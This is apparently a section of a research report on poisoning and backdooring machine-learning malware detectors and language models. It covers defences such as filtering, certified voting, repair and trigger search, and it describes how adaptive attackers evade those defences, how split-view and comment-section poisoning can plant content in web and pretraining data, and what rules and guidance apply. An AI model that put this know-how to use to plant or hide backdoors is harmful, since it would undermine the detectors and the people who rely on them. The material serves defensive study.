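If the vendors' misses were independent, the chance would stay at 5.85% throughout. It rises here because each miss is further evidence that someone has poisoned the source. After two misses, the probability of poisoning is 77%. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* notes more generally that agreement between AI systems can come from a shared weakness, although people tend to take it as a sign of reliability.

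The miss rate also depends on how customers combine verdicts. Some block a file only when several products flag it, because this reduces false alarms. If a customer with five products requires three detections, an attack succeeds when at least three products miss it. In the example, that happens 99% of the time once the source is poisoned, compared with 90% for a single product. The overall miss rate is about 1.1%, nearly twice the rate when one detection is enough.

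Majority voting also performed poorly on the 2008 malware, with at most 5.5% of groups catching all of it. It did better on the 2012 samples. More than a third of the possible groups of 27 or 29 engines caught them all, though few customers could run that many engines.

A customer can test products on known malware and choose those that miss different files. This helps against ordinary attacks, but it gives no upper limit on r. The test files probably do not include the attacker's target, and the source may not have been poisoned yet, so two products could share no misses in such a test and still fail together after a poisoning. The customer would learn more from knowing where each vendor gets its samples and labels, but vendors seldom publish this.

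Insurers have a similar difficulty with past claims. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, 200 using each of the five products, and the same malware attacks all of them. If each product protects either all of its users or none, an average of 58.5 companies are exposed per attack, whether or not the products share a source. With a shared source, all 1,000 are exposed in 0.59% of attacks. If the products had the same error rate but their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 1.5 million attacks. The average claim cost could be the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far larger reserves when the products share a source.

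A good claims record does little to rule this out. Even if the true joint miss rate were 0.59%, an insurer would have a 55% chance of seeing no complete failure in 100 separate attacks. It would need about 500 attacks without a complete failure to reject that rate with 95% confidence, and vendors would probably have changed their data and models by then. An insurer also can't assume that spreading its policies across five vendors spreads the risk five ways, because much of the risk remains concentrated if all five train on the same uploads and verdicts.

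## Detecting poisoned data and repairing trained detectors

A vendor can filter files before training, train in a way that limits the influence of each file, or repair the finished model. Filters have removed most of the poisoned files in some laboratory tests, but they also discard unusual harmless software. Only limiting each file's influence comes with a mathematical guarantee, and that guarantee holds only for a small number of poisoned files.

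### Filtering before training

Most filters look for files that differ from others with the same label. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random features and counts the splits needed to separate each file from the rest. Unusual files need fewer splits. Density-based clustering looks for tight groups of files, because poisoned files share the trigger's values. The spectral method finds the direction in which the files vary most and removes the files furthest out along it.

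A short calculation shows when the spectral method fails. Suppose a fraction ε of the files labelled harmless carries a trigger that moves them a distance α in one direction, and that the files otherwise have variance σ² in that direction. With the poison, the variance becomes

```
σ² + ε(1 − ε)α²
```

If 1% of the files are poisoned and α is 6σ, the variance in the trigger's direction is 1.36σ². The method finds the trigger only if the variance in every other direction is lower. If small business programs such as the invoicing tool differ enough from other software to produce a variance of 2σ² in another direction, the method removes those programs and keeps the poisoned files.

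The team that designed the EMBER triggers tried all three methods on its own attack. The training set held about 300,000 harmless files, 6,000 of them poisoned, and the filters examined only the 32 most influential features. The table shows the results for decision trees and a trigger made of rare values.

| Filter | Poisoned files removed | Other harmless files removed | Triggered malware caught after retraining |
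|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 59.4% |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| Density-based clustering | 3,825 | 102,251 | 74.2% |
| Spectral method | 962 | 45,000 | 71.2% |

The isolation forest removed all the poison, along with about 4% of the other harmless files. When it used every feature instead of the top 32, it found only about 1% of the poison. Clustering removed a third of the harmless files. The spectral method was set to remove 15% of the files and removed 16% of the poisoned ones, so it did hardly better than random deletion.

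Even an accurate filter flags mostly clean files when poisoned files are rare. Suppose a filter catches 96% of poisoned files and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. If 1,000 files in a feed of a million are poisoned, it flags 960 poisoned files and 9,990 clean ones. Many of those clean files will be unusual programs that the vendor needs for training.

New software causes the same difficulty. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues tested DUBIOUS, a detector that adds noise to an input and checks whether the model's answers change in an unusual way. On familiar kinds of network traffic, DUBIOUS caught 96% of the poisoned samples, but it also rejected so much harmless traffic that its overall error rate was 32%. When the researchers left Gmail out of the training data and tested DUBIOUS on Gmail traffic, the error rate was 72%, which is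 worse than guessing.

Their own method measures how much a model's output changes as the noise increases. In one test, the output changed by about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. The best cut-offs across their experiments were between 140% and 160%, so a filter that catches most poisoned samples would probably still reject some Gmail traffic.

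### Scoring groups of files

Two members of the EMBER team later helped develop a filter that judges whole groups of files. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, describe the following steps:

1. Rank the features with a decision tree and keep the most informative ones (16 for Windows programs, four for network traffic).
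2. Cluster the samples labelled harmless.
3. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the samples labelled malicious, on the assumption that both are clean.
4. Measure the model's loss on each remaining cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, and retrain.
5. Stop when the training set includes 80% of the clusters, and discard the rest.

A model that has never seen the trigger in harmless files tends to misclassify the poisoned clusters. Its loss on them stays high, so the process usually stops before adding them to the training set.

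The researchers tested this on botnet traffic and on 60,000 EMBER files, using decision trees in both cases.

| Data | Poisoning ratio | Attack success before | Attack success after | False alarms after | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.21% | 85.93% |
| Network traffic | 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 0.04% | 95.43% |
| Network traffic | 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 0.02% | 96.50% |
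| Windows programs | 0.5% | 24.53% | 6.19% | 2.03% | 98.21% |
| Windows programs | 1% | 34.27% | 7.04% | 2.08% | 98.20% |
| Windows programs | 2% | 59.42% | 20.98% | 2.13% | 98.16% |
| Windows programs | 4% | 98.67% | 6.22% | 2.05% | 98.20% |

The malware figures are averages of only two runs for each of two attacks, so the higher result at 2% poison may be partly due to chance. A variant of the method looks for clusters whose loss drops unusually sharply after the model trains on them. It reduced attack success on the Windows programs to 5.6–7.0% at all four poisoning ratios. On network traffic, it improved F1 by up to 11 percentage points over the fixed 80% cut-off, but stopped fewer attacks.

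To estimate how much deleting suspicious samples hurt the detector, Severi and colleagues also tried keeping them and overwriting their most important features with values from clean samples. For Windows programs, this lowered the false alarm rate to about 1.65%, roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points below the rate with deletion. But overwriting did not stop the attack, and at 2% poison, attack success rose from 59.42% to 68.18%. Even the lower false alarm rate is far above the 0.1% at which earlier experiments tested detectors.

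The method also looks for poison only among samples labelled harmless. An attack such as AndroVenom, which gets harmless apps labelled malicious, would put its poison into the set that the filter treats as clean.

### Limiting the influence of each file

A vendor can also limit the damage without identifying the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into separate parts, train one model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed function of each file determines its part, so adding a file doesn't move any others and changes at most one model and its vote.

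Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a file is malicious. Each poisoned file can turn at most one vote, which reduces the lead by two. After 30 poisoned files, the vote could be tied at 50 to 50. In general, if the winning label has n₁ votes and the other has n₂, the result is certain to survive

```
⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋          added files, if the winner also wins ties
⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋      added files, if the other label wins ties
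```

where the brackets mean rounding down. The 80–20 verdict survives 30 or 29 added files, depending on the rule for ties. Replacing an existing file can use up two of these, because it removes one sample and adds another. The guarantee gives a minimum, and an attacker may need more files in practice, since one poisoned file will not always change a model's vote.

A guarantee against 30 files would cover the five copies of TikTok that misled several Android detectors, but not the roughly 100 apps used in *Jigsaw Puzzle* or the 6,000 files in the main EMBER attack. To guarantee a verdict against 6,000 added files, a vendor would need a lead of 12,000 votes, which would take 12,000 models even if they all agreed. If a training set of 600,000 files were split among them, each model would get only 50 files.

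Small training sets make the individual models less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this effect on three image datasets. The last column of the table shows how many added or removed images the method could tolerate while still guaranteeing a correct answer for at least half the test images.

| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy without poison | Guaranteed tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
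| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 50,000 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |

For the photographs and traffic signs, using more models weakened the guarantee and lowered accuracy, because the models disagreed more. Malware detectors may lose more or less accuracy than image classifiers, but security vendors can tolerate few extra false alarms, so Severi and colleagues consider such guarantees impractical for security products.

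*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a refinement that uses each sample to train several models, which modestly improves the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that much larger gains may be impossible. According to the conjecture, if a learner needs at least n clean samples to classify a file correctly, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. For example, if a malware detector needed 10,000 clean files, a collection of 600,000 could tolerate on the order of 60 poisoned ones. Partition-and-vote comes close to this limit if it uses the most data-efficient models, but the limit has not been proved.

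*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that, for backdoors, the guarantee also assumes the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data. If it does, the vote on malware carrying the trigger is wrong even without poisoning, and the method protects that wrong answer.

### Repairing a trained detector

A company that buys a detector may not have its training data, in which case it cannot filter the data or retrain the detector from scratch. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents a repair method for this situation. The method works on neural networks and needs a small set of files that the defender knows to be clean.

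The method relies on how neurons respond when the trigger is added to malware. In a backdoored network, the outputs of certain neurons change a great deal and push the verdict towards "harmless", while in a clean network the outputs of individual neurons barely change.

The defender does not know the trigger, so PBP looks for these neurons indirectly. It trains a new network on the clean files and also makes it match the averages and variances that each layer of the suspect network recorded during its original training. Those statistics also reflect the poisoned files. PBP treats the parts of the new network that receive the largest updates as likely to carry the backdoor.

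PBP then adds random noise to the suspect network's parameters and fine-tunes it on the clean files. In alternate rounds, it reverses the updates to the suspected parts:

```
θ_new = θ − η g      for the other parts
θ_new = θ + η g      for the suspected parts
```

Here η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss on clean data. The reversed steps damage the suspected parts, and the ordinary rounds restore general accuracy.

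Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on the EMBER backdoor and on an Android backdoor of the *Jigsaw Puzzle* type, which protects a single malware family. The clean files available for repair amounted to 10% of the training data.

| Data | Poisoning ratio | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.23% | 17.83% | 99.01% | 96.57% |
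| EMBER | 1% | 98.79% | 15.44% | 98.94% | 96.52% |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.43% | 17.58% | 98.99% | 96.41% |
| Android | 0.5% | 82.91% | 3.83% | 98.53% | 96.76% |
| Android | 1% | 99.90% | 13.26% | 98.56% | 96.88% |
| Android | 5% | 99.72% | 0.89% | 98.59% | 96.86% |

The abstract's claim that PBP reduces attack success "from 100% to almost 0%" fits some of the Android results but none of the EMBER results. PBP still did better on EMBER than ordinary fine-tuning, which left the backdoor working more than 99% of the time.

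The EMBER result is also hard to interpret, because a network trained on clean data already missed 70.19% of the malware with the trigger. The repaired network did much better than the clean one, so PBP must have done more than remove the backdoor. It also made the network more likely to call files malicious, and the researchers confirm that the lost accuracy came from additional false alarms. Half the EMBER test files are harmless. If all the new errors were false alarms, the drop of 2.4 percentage points in overall accuracy means that the detector wrongly flagged almost another 5% of the harmless files, which is too many for most vendors to ship.

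The Android result is better evidence of repair, since a clean network missed only 0.01% of the triggered malware. Further training on the clean files recovered some of the lost accuracy. At 0.5% poison, accuracy rose from 96.76% to 98.18%, but attack success also rose, from 3.83% to 5.73%. When the clean files were only 1% of the training data, PBP still cut attack success to 4% or less, but accuracy fell to between 91.3% and 95.7%. About 90% of the apps were harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been about 90% accurate.

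Detectors trained with less poison were sometimes harder to repair. One competing method cut the attack success rate on the Android data to 0.01% at a poisoning ratio of 2%, but left it at 81.12% at a ratio of 0.5%. An attack that uses less poison may therefore be harder to find and undo.

All these repairs depend on enough trustworthy files. Severi and colleagues tested Selective Amnesia, which makes a network forget its task by training it on random labels, then retrains it on clean data. On a botnet detector, clean data equal to 1% of the training set did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%.

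### Searching for an unknown trigger

A vendor needs a reason to suspect a detector before repairing it, but an ordinary test set may not reveal a backdoor. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a clean EMBER network scored 98.99%, and backdoored ones scored between 98.94% and 99.07%.

Trigger search looks for the backdoor directly. The defender picks a target answer, such as "harmless", and searches for a small change that makes the model give this answer for almost any input. As *BadLLM-TG* (2026) explains, a defender who finds such a change can add it to training samples, label them correctly, and train the model to ignore it.

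The best-known version, Neural Cleanse, comes from image recognition. For each possible answer, it finds the smallest change to an input that produces that answer, then checks whether one change is much smaller than the rest. An unusually small change stands out among ten answers, but a malware detector has only two, and the changes they require can differ in size for ordinary reasons. Severi and colleagues therefore conclude that the method does not transfer easily to malware detection.

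Another detector, MNTD, trains many clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues report that it scored up to 0.919 against the general EMBER type of backdoor but less than 0.557 against *Jigsaw Puzzle*, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In slides for a talk on PBP, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2025) list Neural Cleanse and two other detectors that *Jigsaw Puzzle* also evades.

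Trigger search works better on language models, at least when the trigger is a short phrase. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two search methods, CSO and ML, on four models. Both always found a one-word trigger. For a three-word trigger, CSO scored 24 to 30 out of 30 and ML scored 7 to 19. For a trigger that also worked through a synonym, CSO scored 14 to 19 out of 20 and ML never succeeded. These scores probably count individual tokens, since the totals are ten for each token in the trigger. If so, CSO recovered complete triggers less often than the scores suggest. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports that CSO was the best of several methods on text classifiers.

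A defender may not need to run the model to find a backdoor's trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on a model's parameters that ranks every token in its vocabulary as a possible part of a trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The test used two small models, each with a few hundred million parameters, and neither was a security product.

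### Why poisoning cannot hide a backdoor cryptographically

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an attacker cannot create a cryptographic backdoor through the labels of poisoned data alone. Such a backdoor would let an attacker with a secret key produce endless triggers, while making it practically impossible for any defender to work out the rule behind them.

Let V(x) be 1 if input x contains a trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker builds a sample S of inputs labelled according to V and trains a model on it. Let B be a simple check of whether the backdoor fires. Then

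```
h(x) = B(Train(S), x)
```

is a procedure that starts from labelled examples and ends with a prediction of V(x). Installing the backdoor is therefore the same as learning the rule. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same training and recover V about as accurately as the attacker installed it. Suppose the backdoor fires on 90% of inputs with the trigger and 2% of the others, and half of all inputs contain the trigger. The defender's copy of the rule is then wrong on 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6% of inputs. Conversely, if nobody can learn the rule efficiently from examples, the attacker's model cannot learn it either.

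The experiments compared two secret rules on lists of 16 numbers, using four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first rule depended on one secret position in the list. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. The second rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples but were right only about half the time on new ones. The defender's reconstructions were also right only about half the time on new examples.

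The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The defender can inspect the whole model and everything it receives as input, and knows the training procedure.
- The rule reaches the model only through the labels, and the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later has to work.
- The defender has as many correctly labelled examples, with and without the trigger, as the attacker used.

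The theorem does not provide a practical detector because of its last assumption. A vendor with hundreds of files marked as containing the trigger would already know about the backdoor. The vendor's training set may well contain such files, but nothing marks them as poison. In one experiment, the defender used trigger search to find examples. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two text strings, but most runs failed when it was ten.

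The second assumption excludes the usual backdoors in malware detectors. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger in harmless files during training and in malware later, so the triggered inputs differ between the two stages and the labels alone do not specify the rule. The theorem leaves open whether such attacks can hide a backdoor cryptographically, and no known poisoning attack does so.

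### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can often design around it. The isolation forest removed all 6,000 poisoned EMBER files because the trigger used rare values. When the trigger imitated combinations of values common in harmless software, the filter found only 204 of the 6,000 files for the decision trees and 175 for the neural network. But this trigger was much less effective even without a filter, so a filter may still be useful if evading it weakens the attack.

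Evading the parameter-reading method had no such drawback for the attacker. An attacker who knew which parts of the model the method examined reduced the method's success from 14 out of 14 to 0 out of 16. In the eight models where the researchers filled the unread parts with noise, the backdoor still worked every time. The trigger remained visible at individual places in some models, so a better way of combining the evidence might find it again.

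There is less evidence for the other defences. At the highest dose, the cluster-scoring filter cut the imitating trigger's success from 49.04% to 1.45% when it used changes in loss. Severi and colleagues suggest that an attacker could mix important and unimportant features so that the poisoned files no longer cluster together, but they did not test this. The attacks used to test PBP predate it, so those results do not show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, six defences failed against Bi-Iocane even though the attacker had not adapted to them. Partition-and-vote is the exception, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, provided the number of poisoned files stays below the limit.

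For a customer with several products, it also matters whether the vendors' defences fail together. In the earlier example, five products each have a 90% chance of missing the target after a poisoning. Suppose every vendor adds a filter that works half the time and, when it works, restores the ordinary 5% miss rate. If the filters succeed or fail independently, the share of attacks that all five products miss falls from 5,905 per million to about 242. If all five vendors use the same filter, so that it works for all or none, the share falls only to about 2,950. Each vendor gets the same protection in both cases, but an attacker who learns to evade the shared filter can evade it at all five vendors.

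## Protecting the shared source and reducing dependence on it

A vendor can filter out bad files only after receiving them, and by then other vendors may have received them too. Labelling services and dataset maintainers can act earlier by recording where each sample and label came from and making later changes visible. Neither step shows that a label is correct, so vendors and customers also need ways to rely less on any one source.

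### Recording where samples and labels come from

A training set may store little more than a file's features and its final label. For the invoicing program, a fuller record would include the account that uploaded it, the time of the upload, each engine's verdict and version, the labelling rule, and the name of anyone who later changed the label.

A vendor that stores only final labels cannot tell which ones depended on an engine later found to be copying false verdicts. If it also stores each engine's verdict, it can recount without that engine. A program with exactly four detections, one of them from that engine, would then fall below a threshold of four. Upload records also let the vendor find everything else a suspicious account submitted. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a related technique in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, called poison forensics, which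 traces a successful attack back to the training samples responsible. This works only if someone notices the attack and the vendor still has the samples.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance recommends keeping this history in a signed, append-only database, where a correction adds a new entry and leaves the old one in place. Whoever makes a change signs it digitally, so others can check who made it. Developers should verify the database's certificate before every training run, and stop and audit the data if the check fails.

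However, an account name does not identify a person. According to Batchelder and Jia, the attackers who targeted Microsoft in 2013 uploaded their files through Tor, a network that hides a user's IP address. A service could refuse anonymous uploads, but it would lose samples from people with good reasons to hide their identity, and an attacker could still open many accounts.

### What a hash can detect

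A cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, turns a dataset of any size into a short string. Changing a single label changes the string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a different dataset with the same string.

Suppose a maintainer finishes a dataset on 1 March and publishes its hash. A vendor downloads the dataset in April, computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares it with the published one.

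| What happened | Result of the vendor's check |
|---|---|
| Nobody changed the dataset | The hashes match |
| On 10 March, an intruder changed the invoicing program's label to "malicious" | The hashes differ |
| On 20 February, an attacker uploaded five altered copies of the program, and the engines flagged them | The hashes match |

In the last case, the dataset was already poisoned when the maintainer computed the hash. The check confirms that the vendor received exactly what the maintainer published, including the five wrong labels. An intruder who can replace both the dataset and the published hash can also defeat the check, so the maintainer should sign the hash.

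### Web datasets that change after publication

Some datasets give an attacker another opportunity because they contain only links. An image dataset, for example, typically lists a web address and a caption for each picture, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten such datasets in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that some of the listed domain names had expired. Anyone who bought one of those names could replace the pictures that all later users would download, while the captions stayed the same. The researchers call this split-view poisoning because the maintainer and the user see different content at the same address.

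By one estimate, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large image datasets, for about $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is roughly 40,000 pictures. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, domains that cost less than $1,000 in total already hosted 0.1% of its pictures.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these collections, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests without serving any pictures. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate local simulation, they replaced 1,000 LAION-400M pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. They also looked for signs that someone had already used the method and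 found none, since the one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a reseller who answered every request with an advertisement.

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the pictures, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The check stops split-view poisoning but discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so a strict check would discard 62% of the pictures still available. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of these. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to pass the check. Three large datasets released after the first version of the study came without cryptographic hashes.

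Wikipedia has a different weakness, because it publishes copies of all its articles twice a month and makes them in a predictable order. An attacker could make a bad edit just before an article is copied, and the edit would stay in the copy even if an editor removed it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They suggest holding each copy back and applying trusted editors' corrections before release. Extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

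Researchers usually identify a malware sample by its hash, which reveals any change to the file but not a change to its label. Two vendors that look up the same file on VirusTotal a month apart may get different verdicts. A dataset maintainer who wants both vendors to train on the same data has to publish the verdicts and scan dates along with the file's hash.

### Poison that is there from the start

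Hashes offer no protection if the poison is already on a page when a crawler first collects it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined how poison could get there through public comment sections. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many language-model developers use, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced comments in their own copies of the pages with test text and ran the copies through a standard preparation process. The test text survived extraction from the page in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the extracted pages passed the filters.

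```
0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055  =  0.0013  =  0.13%
```

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data, the number that worked for Souly and colleagues, would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, but moderators or login requirements would block some of the attacker's comments.

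The number 250 also comes from a backdoor that made models write gibberish. Some developers rewrite web text with a language model before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, this removed that kind of poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims in more natural text. Later fine-tuning on clean data weakened the bias in models trained on comments that favoured one company over a rival. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

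Maintainers can now prevent the 2023 attack on link-based datasets if they publish hashes and users check them. Nobody has an equivalent fix for open web text, which has no trusted original to compare against. Security vendors that build on general language models inherit this problem, and those that train on public uploads have a similar one.

### Binding duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on this subject. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 10 requires them to manage their training data properly, including by paying attention to its origin and labelling.

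Neither article applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*). It postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain both articles. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same dates.

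Most malware detectors will probably stay outside these rules even then. The Act covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so the boundary is not completely certain. A hospital's diagnostic AI may therefore have to meet a legal standard on data poisoning that does not apply to the antivirus product on the same computer.

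Article 53 of the Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. A security vendor can learn something from the summary about the base model it fine-tunes, but the summary does not cover the alerts or malware reports that the vendor adds.

### Official advice

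The other documents are advisory. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages agencies and infrastructure operators to review the joint data security guidance, but does not require them to follow it. Besides signed records, NSA recommends that maintainers publish hashes and that users discard any data that doesn't match them. It also recommends that buyers consider requiring formal certification that a dataset contains no known compromised data, though this would not cover poisoning that nobody has found yet.

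Some of the guidance is poorly suited to targeted poisoning. It treats abrupt changes in performance as a sign of an attack and gradual ones as a sign of ordinary drift, but the overall accuracy of the poisoned detectors tested by Yang and colleagues hardly changed. The guidance also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but extra clean data did little to stop the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues. And it suggests combining several models because poison may affect only some of them, which is a poor assumption when they all learn from the same source.

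NIST's taxonomy is more cautious. It calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends access controls, data checks and records of origin, while listing the limits of each type of defence. Its example of a field where attackers control the files but not the labels is malware detection, but the label manipulation experiments of 2026 have since weakened the assumption that attackers don't control the labels. NIST also lists the ransomware variants on VirusTotal as a real poisoning attack that caused misclassification, which is more than the original case report establishes.

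The newest guidance deals with listing what an AI product contains. A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum elements for an AI version, with ten entries for each dataset. These include the dataset's name, hash, origin, collection method and labelling steps, and whether it derives largely from another dataset. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed on 29 July and is also guidance, but for software in general.

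| Document | Status | Who it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 for new models |
| NIST taxonomy | Advice | Developers and security staff | March 2025 |
| NSA and partners, data security guidance | Advice | Organisations that use AI | May 2025 |
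| G7 list of AI components | Advice | Developers and users of AI | May 2026 |

### Making the shared source less dangerous

**Labels from unrelated engines.** A rule like EMBER2024's, which counts only engines without known ties, forces an attacker to mislead several separate products. It also discards data, especially if the rule for harmless files is strict. If 20 unrelated engines each wrongly flag 1% of harmless programs, independently of one another, a rule that allows no detections discards 18% of those programs. It would probably discard unusual software, like the invoicing tool, most often. If every vendor adopts the resulting labels, they still share any remaining errors. Better labels also don't stop clean-label attacks.

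A vendor can keep a private holdout set of files from its own customers and investigations, and never train on them. Suppose the set contains 10,000 malicious files, ten of them from one malware family. The old detector caught all ten, and the new one misses nine. Recall drops by only 0.09 percentage points, but a file-by-file comparison shows nine new misses in the same family. Retraining always changes some verdicts, so analysts may have to look through dozens of harmless changes to find these nine.

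The vendor's own analysts have to label the holdout files. If the labels come from the shared service and it mislabels a malicious file as harmless, a detector that misses the file will be scored as correct. Analysts' time is therefore the main expense, but the vendor also gives up good training examples to the holdout set and has to keep adding new files to it. The set can't reveal a backdoor unless some of its files contain the trigger.

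Waiting to train on new samples gives antivirus engines time to correct their verdicts, but the detector then learns from older files. In the *BODMAS* tests, a classifier's F1 score fell by an average of about 0.3 points a month. That is only a rough guide to the effect of a 30-day delay, because the monthly scores rose and fell, and detection of new malware families probably suffers most. A vendor could reduce the loss in performance by training on samples labeled malicious at once and delaying only those labeled harmless. This would protect against malware mislabeled as harmless, but not against harmless programs mislabeled as malicious, an error that has been easier to cause on VirusTotal.

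**Shared incident notices.** A vendor that finds poisoned files can warn the others. Microsoft's response to the 2013 attack included a cross-vendor working group, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes sharing information about AI threats between agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. If a notice lists only hashes, recipients can find only exact copies. An attacker might upload 100 slightly different versions of a file, each with its own hash, so the notice also needs upload times, accounts or a description of what the files have in common. Recipients then have to remove the files and retrain their models, which takes computing time and requires new testing. They also have to verify the notice, since a false one could lead every vendor to delete good samples at once.

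### Buying products with different sources

The measures above leave vendors dependent on the same source. A customer can reduce its own dependence by choosing a second product that gets its samples and labels from elsewhere. In the earlier five-product example, each product that did not use the poisoned source made a joint miss 18 times less likely after poisoning. However, the customer must pay for another licence and more staff time. If each product wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files and the customer blocks every file that either product flags, the two together may block up to 0.2% of harmless files. A control that lets only approved programs run does not need malware labels, but somebody has to approve every program and update.

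The harder part is finding out which products have different sources. Vendors seldom publish this, and no rule described here gives a customer the right to a full list of the data behind an ordinary malware detector. Large customers can ask for one in a contract. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) expects that the voluntary AI list may become a reference point for contracts and procurement. Useful questions for a vendor include:

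- Which outside services supply samples, and which supply labels?
- Does the product contain another company's engine?
- What share of the labels did the vendor's own staff or systems check?
- How long does the vendor wait before training on a new harmless label?
- Can the vendor find and remove every file from one submitter?

The answers can still mislead, because datasets with different names may have the same origin. Carlini and colleagues found that two smaller image collections, LAION-Aesthetics and the Public Multimodal Dataset, took almost all their pictures from LAION-2B-en. Two security vendors could name different sample feeds that both redistribute files from VirusTotal. The G7 entry on derived datasets would reveal the shared origin, but only if every supplier in the chain had filled it in.

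Vendors also have a security reason for keeping such lists private. The attack on image datasets was cheap because the maintainers had published every address, so an attacker knew which domains to buy. A public list of a detector's sources would similarly show attackers where to upload. Vendors could instead give the list in confidence to large customers or insurers. An insurer that covers users of several products could compare the vendors' lists and see how many of its policies depend on the same source.
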